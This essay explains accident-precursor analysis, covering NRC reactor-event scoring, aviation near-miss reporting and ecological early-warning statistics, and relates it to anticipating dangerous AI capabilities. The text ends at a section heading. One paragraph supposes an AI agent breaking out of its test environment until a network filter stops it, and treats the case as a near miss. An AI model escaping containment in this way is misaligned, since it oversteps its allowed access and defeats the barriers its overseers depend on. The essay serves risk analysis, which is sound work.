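# Accident precursors and early-warning signals: what nuclear safety, industry and ecology offer for anticipating dangerous AI capabilities

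## What counts as a precursor, a near miss and an early-warning signal

Accident precursors and early-warning signals are observations that people use to try to anticipate rare disasters. Nuclear regulators study equipment failures that might have damaged a reactor core. Airlines collect pilots' reports of near-collisions, and ecologists look for changes in a lake's normal fluctuations that may come before a collapse. AI developers have more recently taken up a similar practice, testing their models for abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, that could make severe harm possible.

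All of these fields have too little data on the events they want to prevent. Tamuz observed in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) that accidents in aviation and nuclear power are too rare to give an organisation many to learn from, and too damaging for it to learn by trial and error. The fields therefore study substitutes that happen more often than accidents, or earlier. These can also be easier to investigate. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a report of a US workshop across several industries, points out that after a near accident the machinery is usually intact and witnesses, less afraid of liability, talk more freely than after a real one. It is harder to show that a substitute is closely related to the accident it stands in for.

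### The terms

A *precursor* is an observed event or condition that forms part of a path to a worse outcome that did not occur this time. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, compares it to a recipe with a missing ingredient. One of his examples is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had about half a dozen recorded takeoffs with debris on the runway, a burst tyre or both before the fatal one. In his scheme, a precursor stops short of disaster because an aggravating factor was absent, a protective factor worked, or both. An investigator therefore has to find out which of these applies.

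A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. People often use "near miss" and "precursor" interchangeably, but *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the academy's volume, advises against this. It defines a near miss as a sequence one event short of an accident, which makes it an especially severe kind of precursor. A driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody has had a near miss. The Millstone 2 nuclear plant had one in the mid-1990s when, as Corcoran recounts, a steam pipe broke while the workers were at lunch, so they were protected by chance rather than by a designed safety barrier.

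A *leading indicator* is a measurement that should change before harm occurs, while a *lagging indicator* counts harm already done. The choice between them affected estimates of the risk from the US space shuttle's heat-shield tiles. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) describes a 1990 study in which she and a student took account of weakly bonded tiles that technicians had found during maintenance. They estimated the risk of an accident from tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A NASA contractor later redid the analysis using the number of tiles that had come off in flight. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate dropped to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000.

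Paté-Cornell is defending her own study here, but the episode supports her on this point, because weak bonds were common enough to measure and lost tiles were not. (Lost tiles are a lagging indicator of weak bonds but a leading indicator of the loss of a shuttle, so the labels depend on which harm one has in mind.) Her indicator was the better one for the tiles, but it did not cover the reinforced carbon on the wing edges, which debris seems to have struck first in the *Columbia* accident of 2003. She says that she did not in general examine that part of the heat shield.

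In ecology, an *early-warning signal* is a statistical pattern in a time series that should appear before an abrupt change. For example, if each day's reading of algae in a lake increasingly resembles the previous day's, the lake may be close to a sudden shift from clear to murky water, even though nothing in the series looks like a malfunction. Engineers use "early warning" more loosely, for any system that alerts people in time to act, such as a siren below a mountain.

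A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that would make severe harm feasible or much easier. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers must be able to identify such abilities, and gave offensive cyber skills and strong manipulation as examples. Whether an ability is dangerous depends on who might use it and for what, which is why *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, holds that the term requires a threat model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. The same skill helps vaccine researchers, so calling it dangerous requires specifying what a malicious user would still lack and how much of that the model supplies.

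### Wide and narrow definitions

The academy's committee deliberately defined precursors broadly for its own discussions, as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents." This included equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes. It also let participants set apart general circumstances, such as an organisation's culture, which may make accidents more likely without belonging to any particular sequence. The definition varies within the volume. The appendix describes its version, events in the accident chain, as narrow. Corcoran reports the workshop's definition as events that *must* occur for the accident to happen in a given scenario, which is stricter still.

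The definition of a precursor affects what people report. If an organisation counts only the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two, it gets a manageable list but may never hear of a dangerous event that nobody had anticipated. If it asks for every small irregularity, false alarms can swamp the staff, and people may conclude that the reporting system has little value. Tamuz gives an example of the first problem, in which air traffic controllers "defined away" the danger of a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York by not reporting it because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error.

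Tamuz also compares two American sources of aviation data. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used computers to record every case in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The counts were reliable but mostly concerned conditions that everyone already knew about. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages, invites pilots and controllers to report anything they consider significant. It has revealed unfamiliar hazards, such as drinking coffee in the cockpit, but the number of reports rises and falls with the incentives to file them, so it can't be used to measure trends in safety. An organisation that wants both to discover new hazards and to count events reliably probably needs two systems, one with a wide definition of what to report and one with a narrow definition.

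The committee's most relevant point for AI is that a precise definition may be impossible for a technology that is relatively new or immature, or that lacks a quantitative risk analysis. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the science of evaluating advanced AI systems as not fully mature, and says that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system is in use. The committee advises that strict reporting systems include a way to report severe surprises that fit no category, and this seems right for AI too.

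Defining a precursor doesn't determine how seriously to take a reported one. A precursor that doesn't lead to an accident shows that something failed but also that the remaining safeguards worked, so it is evidence of both danger and safety. Foam had struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* concluded that NASA had come to regard the strikes as normal because they kept happening without an accident. In a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell finds similar reasoning before BP's 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew hoped that a well that had not yet failed would not fail on their watch.

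### Four ways of using small or early events

Engineers can score an event if they have a model of how the system fails. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a system into components, sets out the sequences of failures that end in an accident and gives each step a probability. The analyst takes the failures that occurred as given and calculates the probability that the rest of the sequence would have followed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has assessed reactor events this way since 1979, according to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. Paté-Cornell's group studied a popular airliner on which rare maintenance errors sometimes made the flaps and slats on the leading edge drop on one side in flight. This had never caused an accident, apparently because it had never happened at a critical time. The group estimated the probability of an accident by calculating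 how likely a drop was during takeoff, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. Errors in the model also make the score wrong. For example, if two failures share a cause but the model treats them as independent, the score will be too low.

Sharing operating experience does not require estimating probabilities. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood the approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in much the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United alerted all its own pilots, but there was no channel for alerting other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of this case, has had its own failures. Its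 analysts noticed that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance, but their findings did not reach the right people at the FAA, and corrective action came only after several accidents.

A third method extrapolates from frequent small events to rare large ones. Corcoran suggests, from anecdotal experience, that frequency falls by about a factor of ten at each step from infractions to compromises, near misses and accidents. A site with 1,000 infractions would then have about 100 compromises, 10 near misses and one accident. The inference works only if small and large events have the same causes and the ratio stays constant. The dispute over the "injury pyramids" of industrial safety is about whether these conditions hold.

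The statistical method that ecologists favour requires a long, regular series of measurements and a theory of how such a series behaves when a stable state weakens. The usual theory is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Analysts can use the method even if nobody has observed a failure, worked out the steps that would lead to disaster, or modelled the system's inner workings in detail. However, they learn little from it about what will go wrong, and they have to assume that the system is heading for the particular kind of change that the theory describes.

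### Detection, false alarms and lead time

Three measures apply to warnings from any method. The *detection rate* is the share of events preceded by a warning. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without an event that still produce a warning. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the event.

The lead time a warning must give depends on the response. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) describes an alarm in the Illgraben, a Swiss catchment, that detects debris flows once they have started. It gives people 5 to 15 minutes, enough to get out of a river bed. At Preonzo, also in Switzerland, monitoring of a creeping slope gave warning on the order of days before some 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down in May 2012, so the authorities could evacuate the factories below. In AI policy, *Evaluating AI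 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. The lead time there has to cover at least the gap between two rounds.

The three measures trade off against each other. A more sensitive smoke detector gives earlier warning but also more false alarms from burnt toast, and after enough of them someone removes the battery. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) models this effect by making the response to an alert depend on what people remember of earlier ones. Choosing the threshold is partly a value judgement, since it means weighing the consequences of needless action against those of a missed event.

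Rarity makes all this worse, and a small calculation shows by how much. Take a signal that catches 90% of coming transitions and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases, and suppose that 2% of cases are about to tip. Of 1,000 cases, 20 are about to tip and the signal catches 18 of them. It also sounds in 98 of the 980 quiet ones. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are right:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

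So roughly five alarms in six are false, even though the signal has its stated accuracy. An alarm still raises the probability of a transition from 2% to about 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look but probably not an evacuation. To make half the alarms correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common tipping is among the cases tested. If a researcher tries the same signal on a collection in which half the cases tip, 90% of its alarms will be right, but that figure is a poor guide to how the signal will perform where tipping is rare.

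### Judging a close call and forecasting a capability

People use this kind of evidence to answer two different questions. One is how close an existing system came to an accident. The event has happened and the system can be inspected, so the analyst asks what else would have had to go wrong. If similar machines run elsewhere, their records help the analyst estimate how often the remaining barriers fail.

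The other question is whether a changing system will acquire a property it does not yet have. The experts predicted the collapse of the slope at Preonzo by extrapolating from its accelerating movement, using a model that relates velocity to the time of failure. An AI capability that no system has shown is harder to predict, because nobody has an equally well-tried model of how abilities develop.

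*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when a capability will appear by monitoring a network during training for a particular internal circuit and an early trace of the behaviour. In the experiments, the full capability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step at which both signs were present. If both showed up at step 10,000, the capability would appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. The paper also proposes minimum standards for any claim of early warning, including a cap on false alarms and cases built so that the capability never appears. It does not claim to show that the method works for the most advanced models, and the method requires someone to name the capability beforehand.

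Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the present system, though they are easy to mistake for forecasts. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models them as estimates of a lower bound on what AI systems can do. A model that passes a test has at least that ability, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers didn't find the right way to draw it out. Using the results to predict what next year's model can do requires a further assumption about the rate of change.

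Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and a network filter stops it. This is a near miss for that agent, and it makes sense to ask how many barriers were left and how reliable they were. The event also shows that the agent could get past the first barrier, which matters to anyone planning to give it more access. It is weak evidence about whether the developer's next model will be able to help design a pathogen, because a system could acquire that ability without having a close call.

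## How the NRC scores a reactor event

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how close an event at a US nuclear plant came to core damage, meaning overheating that damages the reactor fuel. It uses probabilistic risk assessment, which the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400) had applied to reactor accidents. According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an independent group called the Lewis committee reviewed the study and in 1978 advised the agency to apply the same kind of analysis to precursors at working plants. The accident at Three Mile Island happened six months later, and the official inquiry into it called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry.

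The program began in 1979 with an objective that the agency left vague on purpose so that analysts could experiment. By 1983 it had three aims, according to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the NRC's research director: to pick out the events most likely to have led to severe core damage, to find accident sequences that existing risk analyses had missed or predicted poorly, and to estimate how often core damage should occur. Minogue thought the program was most reliable at the first. Its analysts had read 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and listed 169 as significant. He considered the top fifty or so a defensible selection, even though reviewers disputed the probabilities assigned to them.

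### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. In an invented plant, for example, one path starts when the plant loses offsite power, its supply from the grid. Two diesel generators should then start, and either one can run the cooling pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can supply water to carry heat away from the reactor, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If that pump fails too, the core overheats.

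The probability at each branch comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. An "or" joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" joins causes that must occur together. Suppose generator A has a 0.5% chance of not starting, a 1% chance of stopping too soon and a 1.5% chance of being out for maintenance when the plant needs it. Any one of these is enough to make the generator fail, so it fails about 3% of the time. Generator B is identical. If the two failed independently, the chance of losing both would be 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But a batch of bad fuel could stop both at once, so suppose shared causes add another 0.001. The chance of losing both is then 0.0019, about double the chance if they failed independently.

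Give the steam-driven pump a 5% chance of failing, and let the plant lose offsite power 0.03 times a year, or once in about 33 years. The frequency of core damage by this path is

0.03 per year × 0.0019 × 0.05 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

which is about once in 350,000 years. A real plant's model covers many more starting events, and its trees have many more branches. One branch missing here is the chance that the grid comes back before the core overheats. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events*, treat the time to restore power, along with the frequency of losing it, as an important input to plants' risk assessments.

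### The two scores

Analysts use one of two measures, depending on whether anything happened that could have started an accident. A reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) or a loss of offsite power counts as an *initiating event*, for which they calculate a *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP). They treat the initiating event as certain because it occurred, mark the equipment that failed as failed, and give everything else its usual chance of failing. At the invented plant, a loss of offsite power in which all the backups work still scores 0.0019 × 0.05, or about 1 × 10⁻⁴. If generator A fails during the event because of a defective part that B does not have, the score rises to 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.5 × 10⁻³.

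The score includes a 3% chance that generator B would not run, even though it did run on the day, because the score is meant to include what could have gone wrong with the safeguards that worked. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, uses the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama to explain why an event that did not damage the core can still score above zero. Workers there kept water flowing to the reactors partly by improvising power connections to pumps with cable reels from the warehouse. No rule required the warehouse to stock the reels, and one mistake could have undone the work.

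If equipment was unavailable but nothing set off a potential accident, analysts calculate the *increase in core damage probability* (ΔCDP). This is the rise in the plant's core damage frequency multiplied by the time the fault lasted. Suppose that other paths bring the invented plant's total core damage frequency to 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A defective part then disables generator A. The frequency of the path described above rises to 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the plant's total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If nobody notices for 94 days, the score is

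(5 × 10⁻⁵ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) per year × 94/365 of a year ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁵

If technicians had found the fault after nine days, it would have scored just under 10⁻⁶. A serious fault can therefore get a modest score if it is brief. Minogue describes a real case from June 1980, when a Browns Ferry reactor failed to shut down on command. The event scored only about 3 × 10⁻⁴, largely because the shutdown system had last worked a short time before, so it was not listed among the dominant sequences for 1980–1981. Minogue still considered it important evidence about the system's reliability.

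When a reactor trips while some of its equipment is already degraded, analysts should calculate both measures and keep the higher one. The program's thresholds, also listed on the NRC web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, are at least a factor of ten apart. The colours in the table come from a separate rating scheme for inspection findings, but the precursor program often uses them too.

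| CCDP or ΔCDP | Precursor program's label | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁶ | not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ and above | significant precursor | Red |

The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress. The lowest threshold for an initiating event can be higher than 10⁻⁶, which mattered in 2024.

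### From a plant's report to a score

Regulations require the company that runs a plant, the *licensee*, to send the NRC a *licensee event report* after certain kinds of failure or shutdown. Contract reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria. The list includes emergency shutdowns with complications, losses of power or cooling that could lead to core damage, failures in named safety systems, and any event that the licensee itself scores at 10⁻⁶ or more. Reviewers may also select an event because, in their experience, it could have damaged the core. This lets the program catch surprises that fit no category, as the National Academy of Engineering's committee recommended for strict reporting systems. Reviewers screen out about 85% of reports at this stage.

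An NRC analyst first checks whether each of the remaining events can be dismissed quickly. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions may be enough, or a finding that the degraded equipment would still have worked. For example, staff at the Dresden plant in Illinois found air in the piping of an emergency cooling system in November 2023, but a later evaluation concluded that the system could still have done its job.

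The analyst can sometimes also reuse an existing assessment. NRC inspectors rate the risk from a licensee's mistakes under the Significance Determination Process, which produces the colours in the table. Since 2006 the precursor program has accepted these ratings where they cover everything that was wrong at the time. It can't use them if the reactor tripped, if the licensee made no identifiable mistake, or if other equipment was out of service for an unrelated reason that the inspectors did not consider.

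The program does not depend on finding someone at fault, as a 2023 diesel generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows. Inspectors gave the failure a preliminary rating above Green, but the NRC later decided that no performance deficiency by the licensee had caused it, so the failure received no final inspection rating. The precursor analysts then did their own calculation, as explained in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The failure scored 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, so it counted as two precursors.

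### Overlapping failures

Analysts next check whether anything else was out of action at the same time. The NRC calls such overlaps "windowed events". In one NRC example, a cooling pump and a feedwater pump are each unavailable for three months, and the two periods overlap by a month and a half. The analyst scores the overlap separately from the months when only one pump was out. In another example, a reactor trips and all its systems respond properly, but a backup pump that the operators did not need during the trip fails a test 20 days later. If investigators conclude that the pump would not have worked on the day of the trip, the analyst includes its failure in the score.

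The search can miss overlaps because analysts look back no more than a year and may finish before a later report reveals one. Licensees also don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several, so analysts rely on inspection reports and conversations with NRC staff to find these failures.

Planned maintenance needs different treatment, because the risk model already allows for some of it. Suppose a diesel generator has been broken for three months, during which the other was out for 15 hours of maintenance. The NRC's model gives a generator a 1.48% chance of being out for maintenance at any moment, or about 32 hours in three months. The 15 hours are within that allowance, so counting them again would exaggerate the risk. A week of maintenance during a 15-day failure would far exceed the allowance for that period, so the analyst would split the 15 days into 8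 with one generator out and 7 with both out, and add the two scores.

Analysts had already evaluated five reports about chilled-water equipment and an injection pump at the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, when they learned that a relief valve on Unit 1 had failed to open from the control room in October 2024. They then re-evaluated the five reports, assuming the valve had failed too. Hunter (2025), *Final ASP Analysis*, reports a ΔCDP of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve failure, high enough to make it a precursor.

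### Changing the plant's model

If a report reaches this stage, the analyst uses the plant's standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model. The NRC has one for each plant, and the first versions date from 1992. Before then, analysts used simplified calculations, which may have overstated the risk of some events.

The analyst changes the model wherever it does not represent the event. The first estimate leaves out anything the crew might do to recover from the failures. The analyst then considers whether the crew could have restored the lost function another way, or repaired the broken equipment in time. If a licensee argues that a standby system could have replaced a failed feedwater pump, for example, the NRC requires the licensee to show that the plant had a written procedure for using the system at the time, that operators had trained on it, and that they would have had time to put it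 into service. The licensee must also consider whether using the system would have interfered with other recovery work. Equipment that the plant installed after the event does not count.

Some answers will be uncertain, so the analyst changes the doubtful assumptions one at a time to see how much the score changes. For the invented plant, the ΔCDP of 1 × 10⁻⁵ assumed that the defective part was unique to generator A. If investigators could not rule out a shared cause, the chance that generator B would also fail would rise from 3% to about 6%, and the score would more than double.

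Most of the models still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, although all of them have covered earthquakes since the end of 2017 and high winds since 2020. The analyst has to use whatever other studies exist to judge whether such a fire or flood could push the score over the threshold. When scoring a degraded condition, analysts add together the risks from all the modelled hazards, so the same fault can score higher today than it would have ten years ago, when the models covered fewer hazards.

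A second analyst and the branch chief review every evaluation, and the division's managers also review those that cross the threshold. Since 2024 the NRC has sent all preliminary precursor analyses to the licensee for 30 days of comment. It previously did this only for scores of 10⁻⁴ or more. Licensees know their equipment best but have an interest in a low score, and the NRC will probably want documents before it changes an analysis at their request. The NRC then publishes the final analysis and sends it to the licensee to help prevent similar events.

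### Two fires in 2024

On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the reactor tripped. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, which cut one of the plant's two safety-related electrical systems off from the grid, and a diesel generator took over. Operators then had to reduce feedwater flow by hand because the automatic control had stopped responding. The NRC scored the event at 6 × 10⁻⁶ and did not count it as a precursor.

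Four months later, a switchyard fire at South Texas shut down Unit 1, and the NRC sent a special inspection team (NRC, 2024). The reactor had been at full power, and the unit lost all offsite power for more than 15 minutes, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2024* (2024). This event scored 4 × 10⁻⁶, lower than Waterford's score, but the NRC did count it as a precursor.

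This is because the threshold for initiating events varies from plant to plant. The NRC calculates what each plant would score if it permanently lost its normal feedwater and the condenser that turns used steam back into water, while all its safety equipment worked. If the result is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes that plant's threshold. Waterford's threshold is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, three times the score of its fire. South Texas's must have been lower than the 4 × 10⁻⁶ that its event scored.

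The NRC introduced this rule in 1988 to keep routine shutdowns off the list. The rule also gives a higher threshold to plants less able to cope with losing feedwater, so an event at one of them can carry more risk than a precursor elsewhere without qualifying as one. With a uniform threshold of 10⁻⁶, the Waterford fire would have been a precursor. Comparisons between plants should therefore use the scores as well as the number of precursors.

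The cause of the switchyard fire did not affect its score, because analysts treat an initiating event as certain once it has occurred. Inspectors were still reviewing the probable causes in March 2026, and in April the NRC issued a notice of violation in *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026).

### The annual results

Licensees issued 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found that 16 of the remaining 24 were not precursors. The other eight produced nine precursors, because one diesel generator fault at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted once for each of its two reactors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a Waterford diesel generator that failed a 24-hour test in October. The screening process would have missed this failure because the licensee had issued no event report for it.

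Three of the ten were at South Texas, which had had only one in the program's earlier history. Six of the ten involved diesel generators or their supporting equipment. In the eight cases without an initiating event, equipment had been unavailable or degraded for 92 days to a year. A standby machine can be broken for months without anyone knowing, because it runs only during a test or an emergency.

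Only two of the ten had scores from the program's own analysts, both for Unit 1 at South Texas. The others had inspection ratings, and a White rating means only that the increase in risk was between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Over the past decade, about half of all precursors have come from inspection findings.

From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of them, both losses of offsite power, reached 10⁻⁴ and account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. The total for any year therefore depends heavily on whether one of these rare events occurred, and a run of years without one would look reassuring even if the underlying danger had not changed.

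Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for trends over the decade. Only the group for boiling-water reactors, one of the two main US designs, showed a statistically significant trend, a decrease (p = 0.05). With nine tests, one result at that level could easily be chance. Hunter concludes from the absence of increases that licensees' efforts and the NRC's oversight remain effective, but the data give this only weak support. With about seven precursors a year, random variation alone would move the annual count up or down by two or three, so the tests would detect only a substantial change in the rate.

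Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors between 2022 and 2024, tying 1990–1992 for the most in any three years of the program, but the ten-year trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A regulator would have reason to investigate these failures without waiting for the trend to become significant.

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the rules have changed. The number of event reports is near a historical low, but Lochbaum attributes most of the earlier decline, from 3,861 in 1981 to 370 in fiscal year 2013, to changes in what licensees had to report. The NRC has also changed its screening. In the 1970s and 1980s, it typically excluded the failure of a single safety component if a backup remained, though such failures can score above 10⁻⁶. The NRC therefore thinks its early precursor counts are probably too low. If so, the frequency of precursors has fallen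 even further since 1969 than its figures show.

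## How far the nuclear scores can be trusted

People can use the NRC's scores to rank events and decide which to examine first, or add the scores together to estimate how often reactors suffer core damage. The program's first report did both, and its reviewers accepted the ranking much more readily than the estimate.

### Adding up the scores

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, estimated the frequency of severe core damage at US reactors from 1969 to 1979 at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. That is one accident for every 220 to 590 years of running a single reactor. To get the higher figure, they added the scores of the 52 highest-ranked events and divided by the 432 reactor-years in the period:

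(1.0 + 0.39 + 0.25 + 0.30) / 432 = 1.94 / 432 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻³

The 1.0 is the Three Mile Island accident, which counts as certain because it happened. The 0.39 is the Browns Ferry fire. The 0.25 is a March 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where an instrument power supply failed. False readings made the operators slow to send emergency water to the steam generators, and one boiled dry. The other 49 events together contribute 0.30. Three events therefore supply about 85% of the total, and Three Mile Island alone about half.

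A single accident is very weak evidence of how often accidents happen. For one accident in 432 reactor-years, a standard Poisson calculation gives a 90% interval of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² per reactor-year. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran the study, wrote in its preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He asked whether anyone in early 1979 could have said if they should expect such an accident every 4 years or every 100.

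The *Reactor Safety Study* had put the frequency of core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so the new figure looked 30 to 90 times higher. Cottrell thought the two might not differ significantly, given the uncertainty. Severe damage can also stop short of a melt. The NRC still had to tell the boards considering licences for new plants. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, warned them that the estimate was much higher than earlier ones, but said it was a contractor's assessment and not the agency's position. He also said modifications the NRC had required after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and two other events should mitigate about 85% of the risk.

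Analysts can fairly allow for repairs when they estimate the risk at a modified plant. But engineers have had a chance to fix the problems behind every event on record, and the next accident may start with something else.

### How INPO changed the scores

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, reviewed the study in September 1982 and recalculated most of the 52 scores. Science Applications, the contractor that employed both original authors, then set up its own review team. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) compared the two groups' scores in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (the NRC's number for the original study) but did not produce a third set.

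| Event | Original score | With INPO's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | below 0.004 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | below 0.0004 |
| Other 49 events together | 0.30 | below about 0.04 |
| Total | 1.94 | about 1.04 |
| Total per reactor-year | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | about 2.4 × 10⁻³ |

The totals in the last column are simple sums that keep Three Mile Island at 1 and use the original scores for four events that INPO did not recalculate. INPO gave upper limits, so the true sums could be lower. The recalculation cuts the total for events other than the accident from 0.94 to about 0.04, a factor of more than 20. It only halves the frequency, because both columns include the accident. Two groups could therefore agree fairly well on the frequency while disagreeing about nearly every event.

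The fire shows where the disagreement came from. To keep the core covered, the crew needed either a pump that could inject water at high pressure or a way to lower the pressure so that other pumps could work. Minarick and Kukielka treated the high-pressure supply as lost, gave the crew a 0.25 chance of failing to lower the pressure, and gave the low-pressure pumps a 0.1 chance of failing. INPO used 0.05, 0.06 and 0.01. On these numbers the chances of core damage are:

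original: 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

INPO: 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0035

(The published 0.39 also allows for a later loss of long-term cooling.)

Most of the gap comes from the first number. Throughout the fire, a pump that normally serves the control rods was delivering about 100 gallons a minute at high pressure. Forty minutes after shutdown, about 218 gallons a minute would have kept the core covered. According to Basin and colleagues, the operators could have raised the pump's output to about 225 by opening a single valve, but they did not. The original score gave no credit for this option, while INPO gave credit for the pump and for repairs then under way. Both scores depend on the analyst's judgment of how likely a crew in a burning plant was to think of the valve.

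Cottrell gave much the same explanation to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent technical panel. According to the minutes (ACRS, 1983), he attributed the differences to how likely each group thought the crew was to repair failed equipment. The original study weighted a failure by 0.1 if the crew could easily correct it from the control room, by 0.5 if someone had to go to the equipment, and by 1 if no quick repair was possible. INPO had replaced some of the 1s with 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01.

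Basin and colleagues considered the original ranking reasonable, partly because it placed Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco near the top, as people expected. This is a weak test, since those expectations came from the same events. INPO's scores moved Rancho Seco from third to 16th and another event from 44th to second. INPO also judged 14 of the 52 events not significant by its own screening criteria. The scores helped produce a list short enough to study, but the order within it was much less reliable.

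### Counting the same risk more than once

INPO's second objection was that the total counts some of the risk more than once, because it adds together accidents that happened and the probabilities of accidents that did not. This objection would apply even if every score were correct.

Suppose an initiating event happens 1,000 times and two independent barriers stand between it and core damage. Each barrier fails 10% of the time, and the second is needed only if the first fails. On average, ten of the events will lead to core damage.

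| What happened | Number of events | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier worked | 900 | 0.01 | 9 |
| First failed, second worked | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Both failed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 |

The sum is almost three times the true number because it counts accidents that might have followed the 900 uneventful cases, although the accidents that did follow are already counted in the other rows. Minarick told the ACRS subcommittee that his method could overestimate the frequency for this reason, perhaps by a factor of three with the study's event trees if the failures were independent. The lower figure in the published range, 1.7 × 10⁻³, includes an approximate correction for this. Over 432 reactor-years, that figure gives 0.73 accidents, fewer than the one that occurred, so the correction must also reduce the contribution from Three Mile Island.

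An NRC staff reviewer told the subcommittee that giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1 biased the estimate. He proposed calculating a probability for it, as for the other events. In the example, an analyst who scored all 1,000 events at 0.01, whether or not an accident followed, would get the correct total of ten. But the total would then depend entirely on the model, and an actual accident would add no more to it than an event that ended safely.

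Another solution is to use each outcome once, to estimate how often a particular barrier fails. The first barrier failed in 100 of 1,000 cases and the second in 10 of 100, so the expected number of accidents is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is again ten. Bayesian methods extend this to barriers with very little data. If the second barrier has been needed only five times and has always worked, simple division gives a failure probability of zero, which isn't credible. If earlier evidence is equivalent to one failure in ten uses, combining it with the five successes gives one failure in fifteen, or about 7%. The result depends on how much weight the earlier evidence deserves.

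Double counting affects totals and leaves the score of any single event unchanged.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

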